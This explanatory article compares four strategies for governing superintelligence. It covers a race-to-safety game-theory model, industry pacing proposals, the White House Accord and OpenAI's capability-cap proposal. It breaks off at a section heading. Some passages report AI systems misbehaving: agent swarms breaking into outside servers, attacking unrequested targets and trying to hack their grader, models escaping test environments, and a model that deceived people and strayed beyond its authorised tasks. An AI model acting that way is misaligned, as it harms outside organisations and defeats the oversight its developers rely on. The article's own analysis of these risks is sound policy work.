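# Four strategic options for artificial superintelligence: careful development, a single permitted developer, a pause on superintelligence, and a pause on all new AI

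## What superintelligence is and how the four options are defined

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is hypothetical AI that would greatly exceed human ability in almost every domain that matters. Several of the largest AI companies are trying to build it, and researchers, campaigners and some of the companies' own staff have proposed ways to keep the attempt from ending in disaster. The proposals range from stricter testing to a worldwide halt on AI progress. In November 2024 David Wood, a futurist with the group London Futurists, sorted them into four options: let many organisations develop ASI carefully, allow only one to do so, pause the steps that lead to ASI, or pause all new AI.

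### From today's models to superintelligence

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of ASI. The one above is close to the definition in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a game-theory paper on whether states might accept a moratorium, which calls its definition the least controversial. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank, called for a prohibition in its Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025. The announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), sets a lower bar, defining superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, sets a much higher bar. It requires an ASI to reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a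 single problem with the technology of 2010, and to finish in perhaps a tenth of the time.

The difference between these definitions matters when drafting a law. A system that outperforms every individual at most mental work, but not a large research organization, would be banned under the institute's definition but allowed under DeepMind's.

Human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual intermediate milestone on the way to ASI. Genewein and colleagues define it as a system that handles most cognitive tasks about as well as the median person. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, are each superhuman in only one field, so they count as neither AGI nor ASI. The step from AGI to ASI may be shorter than the definitions suggest, because AGI would be software. Its owner could copy it, memories included, run the copies in parallel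 and at higher speed, and share what one copy learned with all the others.

Today's most capable AI models, called frontier models, do not fit neatly on this scale because they are already superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to count as AGI by DeepMind's measure. The achievements that Genewein and colleagues list include a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks.

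Much of this progress comes from compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI. They often measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a chip. Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of compute by multiplying three factors. Each year, hardware provides about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on it, and better algorithms need only about a third of the computation for the same result. The product is 11.25, which they round down to tenfold growth a year in "effective compute". Each factor is uncertain, and multiplying them makes the product more uncertain. Regulators are also interested in compute because they can find chips and power stations more easily than ideas.

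Researchers worry more about another source of speed, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over designing and training their successors. Fortune (2026) describes the worry as an interaction between this loop and misalignment, the risk that a system's goals or behaviour diverge from what its developers intended. People would have less time to find a fault before the faulty system helped build a stronger one. How fast the loop could run is an open question. The growth rate could in principle keep rising, but finite systems meet frictions in practice, and Genewein and colleagues do not know at what point these will start to slow AI research.

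### Loss of control, misuse and war

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path for people to regain it. For this to happen, systems would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives them the opportunity.

The tendency can arise without anyone intending harm. In one experiment that the report describes, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin in a video game, and the coin was always in the same spot during training. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned the wrong goal, and its training had not exposed the mistake. Such a mistake is harmless in a game, but if a system could make long plans and deceive its overseers, people might discover the mistake too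 late to correct it.

The report appeared in February 2026, drew on evidence published before December 2025, and judged that the systems of that time lacked the necessary capabilities. That judgement now looks at least partly out of date. In July 2026, according to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked three other organisations during tests. People had switched off some of the safeguards in these cases, so the incidents are better evidence of what the models can do than of how often they would do it in ordinary use. In the same month, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) stated that behaviour that undermines control had become a major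 practical challenge for safety testing.

Some experts consider human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never acquire the abilities to cause it or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 10% if AI progresses rapidly by 2030. Catastrophe here means the death of more than a tenth of the world's people within five years.

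Misuse is a separate danger, because the wrong person could use even a perfectly obedient system. The standard example is a criminal or rogue state using AI to design and spread a deadly disease. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had blocked attempts to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons. Solving the control problem would not remove this danger, and might make AI more reliable for attackers.

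War could break out before anyone builds ASI. In *The Oligarch Control Problem* (2025), Wood argues that the owners of very powerful AI would have good reason to fear attack by one another, especially if the next advance promised one of them a brief, unique advantage. An owner who expected to lose the race would then have a motive to strike first. This could happen even if ASI were safe or impossible, as long as rivals believed it would be decisive.

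The choice is now urgent because people in the industry expect the self-improvement loop soon and doubt that they can slow it alone. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which notes that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" if one takes the stakes seriously, as Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favour slowing or stopping frontier development.

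"Slowing or stopping" can mean several different policies, though, and someone who agrees that AI should "slow down" could support any of them. The 1,171 employees asked the US government to support international work on the tools for a deliberate slowdown, in case one proves necessary. The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition until there is both broad scientific consensus that ASI will be safe and strong public support. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI's leaders suggested either a joint project under major governments that many current efforts would join, or a yearly cap on the growth of AI capability.

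### Wood's four options

Wood published *Preventing unsafe superintelligence* (2024) on 17 November of that year to untangle proposals of this kind. His four choices, with his own labels in quotation marks, are these:

1. Careful development ("Be careful with ASI"). Many organisations each pursue their own course toward ASI, under pressure to be very careful and to put far more effort into safety than they do at present.
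2. Single-actor restriction ("Restrict ASI"). Only one organisation in the world may do work that could lead to ASI. The purpose is to end the race, since a race needs at least two runners.
3. ASI pause ("Pause ASI"). International agreements forbid every organisation, anywhere, to take specific steps that might bring about ASI, until it is absolutely clear how to ensure that ASI is safe.
4. All-AI pause ("Pause all new AI"). Nobody anywhere may make a platform-level improvement in AI capability until it is absolutely clear that such improvements will not start a slide toward ASI. A platform-level improvement is an advance in the underlying AI systems, as opposed to a new use of existing ones.

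Wood sorts the options by how many organisations in the world may legally develop and deploy "what could become ASI". Careful development permits many, and a single-actor restriction permits one. Both pauses permit none, and they differ in which work they forbid.

Wood explains the difference between the two pauses later in the article. An ASI pause forbids a list of specific steps and allows everything else. As a possible list, he points to *A Narrow Path*, a proposal by the campaign group ControlAI. Among other things, it would prohibit AI systems that improve other AI systems at machine speed. An all-AI pause forbids every general advance, including those that look harmless, on the grounds that nobody can yet reliably tell which ones are.

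The two pauses also end on different conditions. People must know how to make ASI safe before they lift an ASI pause, but they can lift an all-AI pause once they know which improvements do not lead to ASI. They could learn this while ASI safety remained unsolved, and it would then make sense to replace the all-AI pause with an ASI pause that uses this knowledge to decide which improvements to prohibit.

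The second question also matters for the single-actor restriction, since everyone outside the permitted organisation needs to know what they may not do. Suppose a software company discovers a training method that makes its general-purpose model much better at reasoning. Under careful development, the company may use the method if it tests the result properly. Under a single-actor restriction, someone must first decide whether the method could lead to ASI; if it could, only the permitted organisation may use it. Under an ASI pause, the company must check the list to see whether the method is allowed. Under an all-AI pause, the company may not use the method. Under all four options, it could keep selling its existing model to hospitals.

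Much therefore depends on how the phrase "what could become ASI" is interpreted, and Wood does not define ASI in the article. In his December 2025 post, he describes it as AI that outperforms the collective abilities of all humanity. The rules would have to apply well below that very high threshold, to systems whose potential to become ASI is still a matter of judgement.

By "Restrict ASI", Wood means that the whole world accepts a restriction from which only a "single global body" is exempt. He pictures a carefully picked group of people building ASI, watched by leading safety researchers and economists. The label could be misread as one company or country restricting itself while the others carry on. A country that stops work alone does not change what its rivals may do, and its restraint falls under none of the four options unless others join.

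Critics often target this unilateral case. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, which warned that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". This is a serious objection to stopping alone, but it does not apply to a single-actor restriction or either pause as Wood defines them. Those rules would also bind China, and Wood insists that any agreement must include both China and the United States. Critics can fairly ask whether such an agreement is achievable.

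According to Wood, each of the four options relies partly on voluntary cooperation out of enlightened self-interest and partly on national and international rules backed by sanctions. Careful development can include legally required safety tests. The pauses need the great powers' consent, since no higher authority could make them sign. Once they had signed, they would have to compel their own companies to comply, and Wood also expects them to prevent countries outside the agreement from breaching its terms. The balance between cooperation and compulsion can also shift over time. OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 that companies might first voluntarily adopt some of what an international inspectorate would one day require, and that individual countries might follow.

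Wood thinks there are strong arguments against every option. Careful development fails under competition, because some companies or armed forces will cut corners for fear of losing, and the careful ones will fall behind. The other three options seem to need an impossible degree of global cooperation for an implausibly long time, and they may hold back tools that could cure cancer, limit climate change or defend against a rogue ASI. As part of a seven-point case for agreement between states, Wood replies that "passive AI", useful systems that people keep below the level of ASI, can deliver those benefits. He concedes that this reply is weaker for an all-AI pause, which would also stop passive AI from improving. Partly for that reason, he would begin with an ASI pause and keep the option of switching later.

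## Careful development by many organisations

Careful development is the closest of Wood's four options to how the world builds AI now. Proposals of this type aim to change how much care developers take and who can require them to take more, without limiting the number of developers.

Some supporters think that having many developers is itself a protection. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, write in *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes that people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

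### Promises, audits and laws

Careful development comes in three grades: voluntary promises, outside audits, and laws that can block a model. They differ mainly in who can stop a developer that wants to go ahead.

Under voluntary promises, the developer alone decides which tests to run, what result would be bad enough to delay a model, and whether to tell anyone. The government need only offer help. For example, under an executive order that President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026, federal officials may vet the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before release, but Newsday reported that developers choose whether to take part. It is hard for outsiders to hold a company to a promise if they have not read its terms. In September, a group of policy advocates used their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to ask Trump to publish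 the framework behind the order.

An outside audit is carried out by people who do not work for the developer. Amodei favours a demanding form of it in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026). Each frontier company would give a team from an independent evaluator, such as the research group METR, ongoing access much like an employee's. The team would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess both the training process and the finished model. Amodei borrows the idea from banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's own staff. An outside audit requires a developer to show its most secret work to outsiders. It requires less of governments, though somebody has to decide who is qualified to audit. Its weakness is that auditors may have no power to make a company fix the faults they find, and a company that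 picks and pays its auditor can also replace that auditor.

If a law can block a model, the government makes the final decision on whether it is released. The developer must submit to tests it did not choose and may never be able to sell a model it paid to train. The government needs staff who understand the tests, a legal standard for acceptable risk, and a procedure for companies to contest decisions. Such a law still counts as careful development because any company that meets the standard may go ahead, but it applies only to developers under that government's jurisdiction.

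### Why competition might punish care

The objection that competition leads developers to neglect safety is older than Wood's article. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents it as a small mathematical model.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The number µ represents the importance of capability. When µ is large, teams differ in capability by much more than a team could gain by skipping precautions.

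A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams, ranging from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In an example with two teams, µ = 1 and *e* = 1, neither team knows how capable it or its rival is. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and nothing goes wrong, so each has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5% and its expected payoff to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54. The other team has the same incentive. Once both have made the cut, their chances are equal again, but the winner's AI fails one time in ten, so each team expects only 0.45. Each team still gains by cutting further until both reach *s* = 0.5, where another cut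 would add more danger than advantage. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing only its own choice. The chance of disaster is 50%, and each team expects 0.25, half of what it would expect if both chose full safety.

In general, teams without information choose *s* = µ/(*en*) if µ is smaller than *en*, and *s* = 1 otherwise. Armstrong and colleagues derive this by comparing what a team gains and loses by reducing its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the gain is ε*se*/µ. The loss is the extra risk ε in the one case in *n* where the team would have won anyway. In equilibrium the gain and loss are equal. The number of teams affects only the loss. With more teams, each is less likely to be the one whose AI fails, so it has less reason to keep its safety high. When µ = *e*,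 five teams would choose *s* = 0.2, and the chance of disaster would be 80%.

Knowledge makes things worse. The formulas give these chances of disaster at µ = 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

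A team that knows only its own capability will take risks with safety if that capability is low. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1, so a close race is dangerous. Which of these two cases is worse depends on enmity and on µ, but the risk is always lowest when teams don't know any capabilities, including their own.

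Halving the enmity lowers the risk in every row of the table, and eliminates it for two ignorant teams. Adding teams usually raises the risk, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. At µ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats four others. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest merging teams, building trust between them, and favouring technical approaches in which cutting corners saves little time.

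A real AI industry could be safer or more dangerous than the model predicts. The model has a single race with a single prize, whereas real companies release one AI system after another and can learn from small accidents. The model also assumes that teams know exactly how dangerous their choices are. A team that underestimates the danger would take fewer precautions than the formula predicts.

The arithmetic is also an argument for regulation. The two ignorant teams each give up half of their safety, but neither gains an advantage because both give up the same amount. A rule that held every team at *s* = 1 would leave each team's chance of winning unchanged and double its expected payoff. With five teams, the expected payoff would rise fivefold, from 0.04 to 0.2. A company might therefore sincerely want a law that forced it to take precautions it would not take alone, provided that the law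 also bound its rivals.

### The race to the top

Amodei thinks that competition can also encourage companies to be careful. In the strategy he calls the "race to the top", one company shows by example that a safety practice is workable, and ordinary market forces then push others to copy it. He does not mean that a responsible company should rush to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. He says that this strategy led to the founding of Anthropic.

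His best evidence comes from hiring. He writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of a particular practice, and that he asks each of them to give this reason to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Companies can also adopt safety techniques that a rival publishes, and published risk analyses help the public supervise the whole industry.

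Armstrong and colleagues' race model subtracts all of *s* from a team's capability, so safety only slows a team down. Amodei in effect disputes this scoring. If better recruits and more loyal customers restored half the speed that a careful team loses, then at µ = 1 and *e* = 1, two ignorant teams would choose complete safety. Five would choose *s* = 0.4 instead of 0.2, and the risk would fall from 80% to 60%. So a race to the top could make a small field safe but still leave a crowded one in great danger, unless reputation restored nearly all the lost speed. Nobody has measured how much it restores. Amodei's hiring story shows that it restores some, at least for practices that a job candidate can see and describe.

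He admits that the strategy has a tension. A company can do more to raise other companies' standards if it leads, but leading also speeds up the field. He writes that Anthropic has made many mistakes in handling this, but he thinks its record supports the strategy overall, and he points to times when it gave up revenue or much of its commercial lead.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, sees the tension as the main problem. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he argues that Anthropic is running both a race to superintelligence and a race to the top on safety, and draws other companies into both. The extra speed might be justified if the race to the top led to high enough safety standards, but Mowshowitz considers the level "woefully inadequate". Amodei grants in a footnote that a company can set an example without being in the lead, though less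 powerfully. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic could therefore do much of the good from second place, with less of the harm.

Mowshowitz's deeper complaint is that Amodei assumes, without arguing for it, that competent, moderately cautious engineering can bring the risk down to an acceptable level. The strategy makes sense only if this is true. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems in practice, but he does not think this settles the matter for superintelligence. In the race model, a team can always choose *s* = 1 if it accepts the trade-off. If nobody knows how to build a safe ASI, no team can reach *s* = 1, however much it is willing to give up, and a better reputation or a stricter auditor would not change that.

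The hiring mechanism has a smaller flaw. Mowshowitz notes that candidates who want a job at Anthropic have an incentive to praise its practices, so rivals may get a false idea of what recruits care about. He still expects the effects to be good in most cases.

### What the companies did in autumn 2026

Amodei's September essay began the busiest period yet for careful development. He wanted the industry to slow down for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because recursive self-improvement was starting. Second, he was alarmed by the July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed individual members for the success of the group, and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared, though he gave no calculation, that within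 six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

He proposed pacing, which he distinguished from a halt. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and outside evaluators would confirm that they did. He had seen little point in the idea in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 there was plenty to study, and he thought an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. His plan began with embedded evaluators, followed by agreed limits on speed among companies in democracies, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. He warned that some agreements between companies raise legal problems and would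 need government support.

Other laboratories declared their agreement within hours. That was encouraging for the race to the top, but declaring agreement requires no sacrifice, and a team in the race model could announce one safety level and choose another. Actions that require a company to give up time or money are better evidence.

At the end of the month, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it deceived people more and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. No law required OpenAI to hold the model back, so competition does not always defeat care.

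Evidence for the other side emerged the same week. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, recounts a New York Times investigation which found that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Altman said that OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", while the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. OpenAI soon rejoined the race, releasing a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as Mowshowitz recorded in his newsletter *AI #195*.

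Anthropic announced its own restraint on 30 November, with the second essay. It postponed training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Developers would use the time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. Anthropic also began to wait 14 days after training each model before letting it do research aimed at improving future models. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning of trading is weak evidence for Amodei's claim that a company can slow down without commercial ruin.

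Delaying a model's release does less for safety if the developer keeps using the model internally. The Axios article *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (24 November 2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had found these models, which were far more powerful than their public ones, hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought they could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. An unreleased model can still break out of a test environment or help to build a more dangerous successor, so a careful regime has to cover training and internal use as well as sales.

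### The White House Accord

The most formal promise of the autumn was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump signed it on 29 September with the leaders of six companies: Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general, so the accord covers today's frontier models and is not specifically about ASI.

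Each company committed itself to four layers of control, which Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes in detail:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how well aligned it is, during training and in use. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and they should keep models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
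2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved and oversees the repairs.

The clause about hacking followed several recent incidents. Anthropic had already reported four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents in which models got out of their test environments (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

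The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn its steps into law over time. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said that the companies were "accepting responsibility", whereas Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

The accord does not fit into a single grade because it is a voluntary promise to undergo an outside audit. It gives some support to the idea of a race to the top, since five other companies promised some form of outside assessment 17 days after Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators on 12 September. But the accord is weaker than Anthropic's commitment, because its auditor assesses whether a company's controls operate as the company intends, which is a narrower task than working inside the company with an employee's access.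 All four layers also concern how a company supervises its models. None of them limits how capable a model may become or how fast the company may move on to the next one, so a company could satisfy all four and race as hard as before.

On 3 December the White House added deadlines. The six companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire their outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The auditors will therefore start work a month before the standards are due. The deadlines make it easier to check whether a company has done what it agreed to, but they add no penalty if it has not.

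### From promises to law

Amodei does not think that promises will be enough. Even if Anthropic and most other frontier companies operated safely, he writes, "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out the five elements that he wants in any American law on frontier AI:

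1. *Risk assessment.* A company assesses the risks each time it starts to train a new frontier model or to use one internally. It also discloses serious incidents, and shares the most sensitive information with evaluators or regulators.
2. *Testing and auditing.* Government agencies, or organisations that they license, test every frontier model for risks in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other areas of national security. The government can block a commercial release, and also training or internal use, if the risk to the public is unacceptable. A defined administrative process guards against arbitrary or secret decisions.
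3. *Embedded evaluators.* Every frontier company gives them roughly the access that an employee has.
4. *A speed limit on self-improvement.* For a set period after training, a company may not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models.
5. *Pacing.* The law moderates the rate at which AI capabilities advance across the industry.

The second element puts this proposal in the strictest grade of careful development, and the reference to training and internal use closes the gap that the Axios report exposed. The fourth element is newer. Amodei wants to keep recursive self-improvement from running without people, and he suggests a legal wait of 60 to 90 days. Even if every other step in the cycle took no time, a 60-day wait would limit the loop to six rounds a year, and a 90-day wait to four. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would allow 26. Amodei is thus proposing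 a legal wait at least four times as long as Anthropic's voluntary one. Under the race model, one would expect this from a company that wants more safety than it can provide alone without falling behind.

A waiting period limits the number of rounds but not the size of each, which is presumably why Amodei adds a separate rule on the overall pace. The waiting period also depends on what "significantly" means. A company could train a series of models, each only a little better than the last, and argue that none triggered the wait. Inspectors would need to see how the company uses its models day to day, which embedded evaluators could do far more easily than an agency that tests finished products.

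The November principles are tougher than the draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating confidentially in Congress a few weeks earlier. Politico published the draft on 16 October, and *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) describes the reaction. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would not have required evaluators to have a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. That is hard to prove about a system whose danger lies in what it might do later, and far harder than showing an "unacceptable" risk through an administrative process. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

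In the November essay, Amodei says that a federal law should mainly set a minimum standard, and that states should be free to go further in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, even if they have complied with every rule. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. He calls liability a vital tool that is not enough on its own, because the incentives do not line up. In an ASI disaster, for example, a company could cause far more damage than it could pay for.

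Critics of the industry can cite the leak as evidence that the company most associated with safety privately circulated a bill with a weak power to block models. Amodei's defenders can reply that a stricter proposal followed public criticism, much as the race to the top predicts when voters and journalists are watching.

Passing such a law soon will be difficult. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and have promised to regulate AI. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks some Republicans may now be willing to cooperate.

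An American law would not bind Chinese developers either, so Amodei wants to slow them by other means. He would stop exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China and block Chinese companies from renting foreign data centres remotely. He also wants better protection of model weights and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. If these measures work, American companies can be careful without losing their lead. He also supports talks with China on safety and has welcomed a new hotline for reporting incidents. In the race model, his plan can work only as long as the handicap on Chinese teams slows them more than the rule slows American teams.

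### A cap on superintelligence

On the day of Amodei's second essay, OpenAI published a proposal that is harder to classify. In it, Altman and Brockman call for shared standards based on two principles, which Downes (2026) quotes in *People must remain in control of the future*. The first is that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The second is that a company should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before it passes each successive capability threshold.

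OpenAI's argument for limits on superintelligence differs from the usual one about misalignment, because it holds that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, reports that the company would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. The limits could loosen as confidence in safety and security techniques grows and as people become more capable. If this argument is right, passing an alignment test is not enough to justify the next step in development, and people would also have to be able to understand the resulting AI well enough to control it.

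*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki had proposed a week earlier that laboratories define these limits using perplexity, a standard measure of how well a language model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in twenty has a perplexity of 20, and a model that predicts text better has a lower perplexity. According to Kanchwala, in *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki considers the matter urgent because he thinks AI-driven research could bring rapid breakthroughs in training as early as 2027.

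A laboratory can calculate perplexity for any language model, early in development and without designing a new test. But the result depends on the text used, so all laboratories would have to use the same text and keep it out of their training data. Perplexity also measures a single model working alone. Two companies with equally good models would have very different powers if one of them ran a million copies with access to the internet. A limit "relative to people" also requires a way to translate a score for predicting words into a comparison with human abilities such as planning or deception.

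A shared scale would also let each company see how far ahead its rivals are. In the race model, this can lower or raise the risk. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and µ = 1, publishing everyone's capability lowers the risk from 56% to 42%. With an enmity of 1 and µ = 2, it raises the risk from 33% to 42%. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust on which an agreement depends. Embedded evaluators would partly solve both problems, since they could confirm that a company is below the limit without telling its competitors by how much.

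Whether the proposal is careful development or an ASI pause depends first on where the limit is set. OpenAI's wording, a limit on how smart superintelligence becomes, implies that companies will build some form of superintelligence. If the limit allowed AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly everything, many companies could reach ASI while obeying it, and the proposal would be careful development with a series of checkpoints. If it allowed only a modest advantage over people, nobody could build ASI while it held, and the proposal would in effect be an ASI pause. Since the limit is meant to move, the same agreement could start as a pause and become careful development without anyone announcing the change. Downes, a Canadian researcher on learning technology, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits, and expects the permissive reading to prevail.

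The conditions for going further also differ. Wood would lift an ASI pause only when it is absolutely clear how to make ASI safe. OpenAI would let companies advance one threshold at a time when safeguards are "sufficient", which is a lower standard. Companies could dispute what counts as sufficient at every step, and commercial pressure would always favour proceeding.

The proposal also lacks an enforcer. OpenAI addresses it to the other frontier laboratories, whereas an ASI pause would bind every organisation. The limit would be a voluntary promise, and each laboratory would face the same choice as the two teams at full safety, where a small secret cut in safety raises the expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.54. OpenAI's proposal is therefore the weakest grade of careful development, with an unusually ambitious goal. A national law could make the limit binding on companies within one country.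 The limit would become an ASI pause only if governments extended it to everyone and set it low enough to prevent anyone from building ASI.

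## Restricting superintelligence work to one organisation

When rules bind many developers, each can still gain by cheating. Restricting the work to one developer removes that incentive because there are no rivals to beat. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team with no competitors wins whatever it does. Cutting safety would only add danger, so the team chooses full safety (*s* = 1). In practice, someone has to own that team, and someone has to prevent everyone else from developing superintelligence.

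### Who would own the only developer

The organisation's owner could be a joint international body, one state or alliance, or one company. Only the joint body matches the "single global body" Wood has in mind. Countries that join it give up their own work toward ASI but share control over the work that continues.

A state or alliance that merges its own laboratories has made no such bargain with the countries outside. Closing every American laboratory but one would not stop a Chinese one. Unless the outside countries agree to stop, or the state or alliance can force them to, the merged project will still be competing with them, though it will be stronger and have fewer competitors. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes such a project, a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies.

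If the owner were a company, the ban would protect a private monopoly, and officials would have few independent experts to help them judge its work. A company could also become the only developer even without a ban, if its AI improved itself too fast for others to catch up. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a note from the research organisation Forethought, argues that governments could prevent this. They could make the leader sell cheap access to models close to its best, or sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute. Rising costs need not leave only one company either, since two can make a profit if total revenue is more than double the cost of training.

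Joint ownership of a project does not by itself restrict development to a single actor. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) urges a group of "AI bridge powers" to build frontier models together, which would add a developer to the race. The aim is largely to protect their sovereignty while the United States controls about 75% of AI compute.

### Designs for a sole developer

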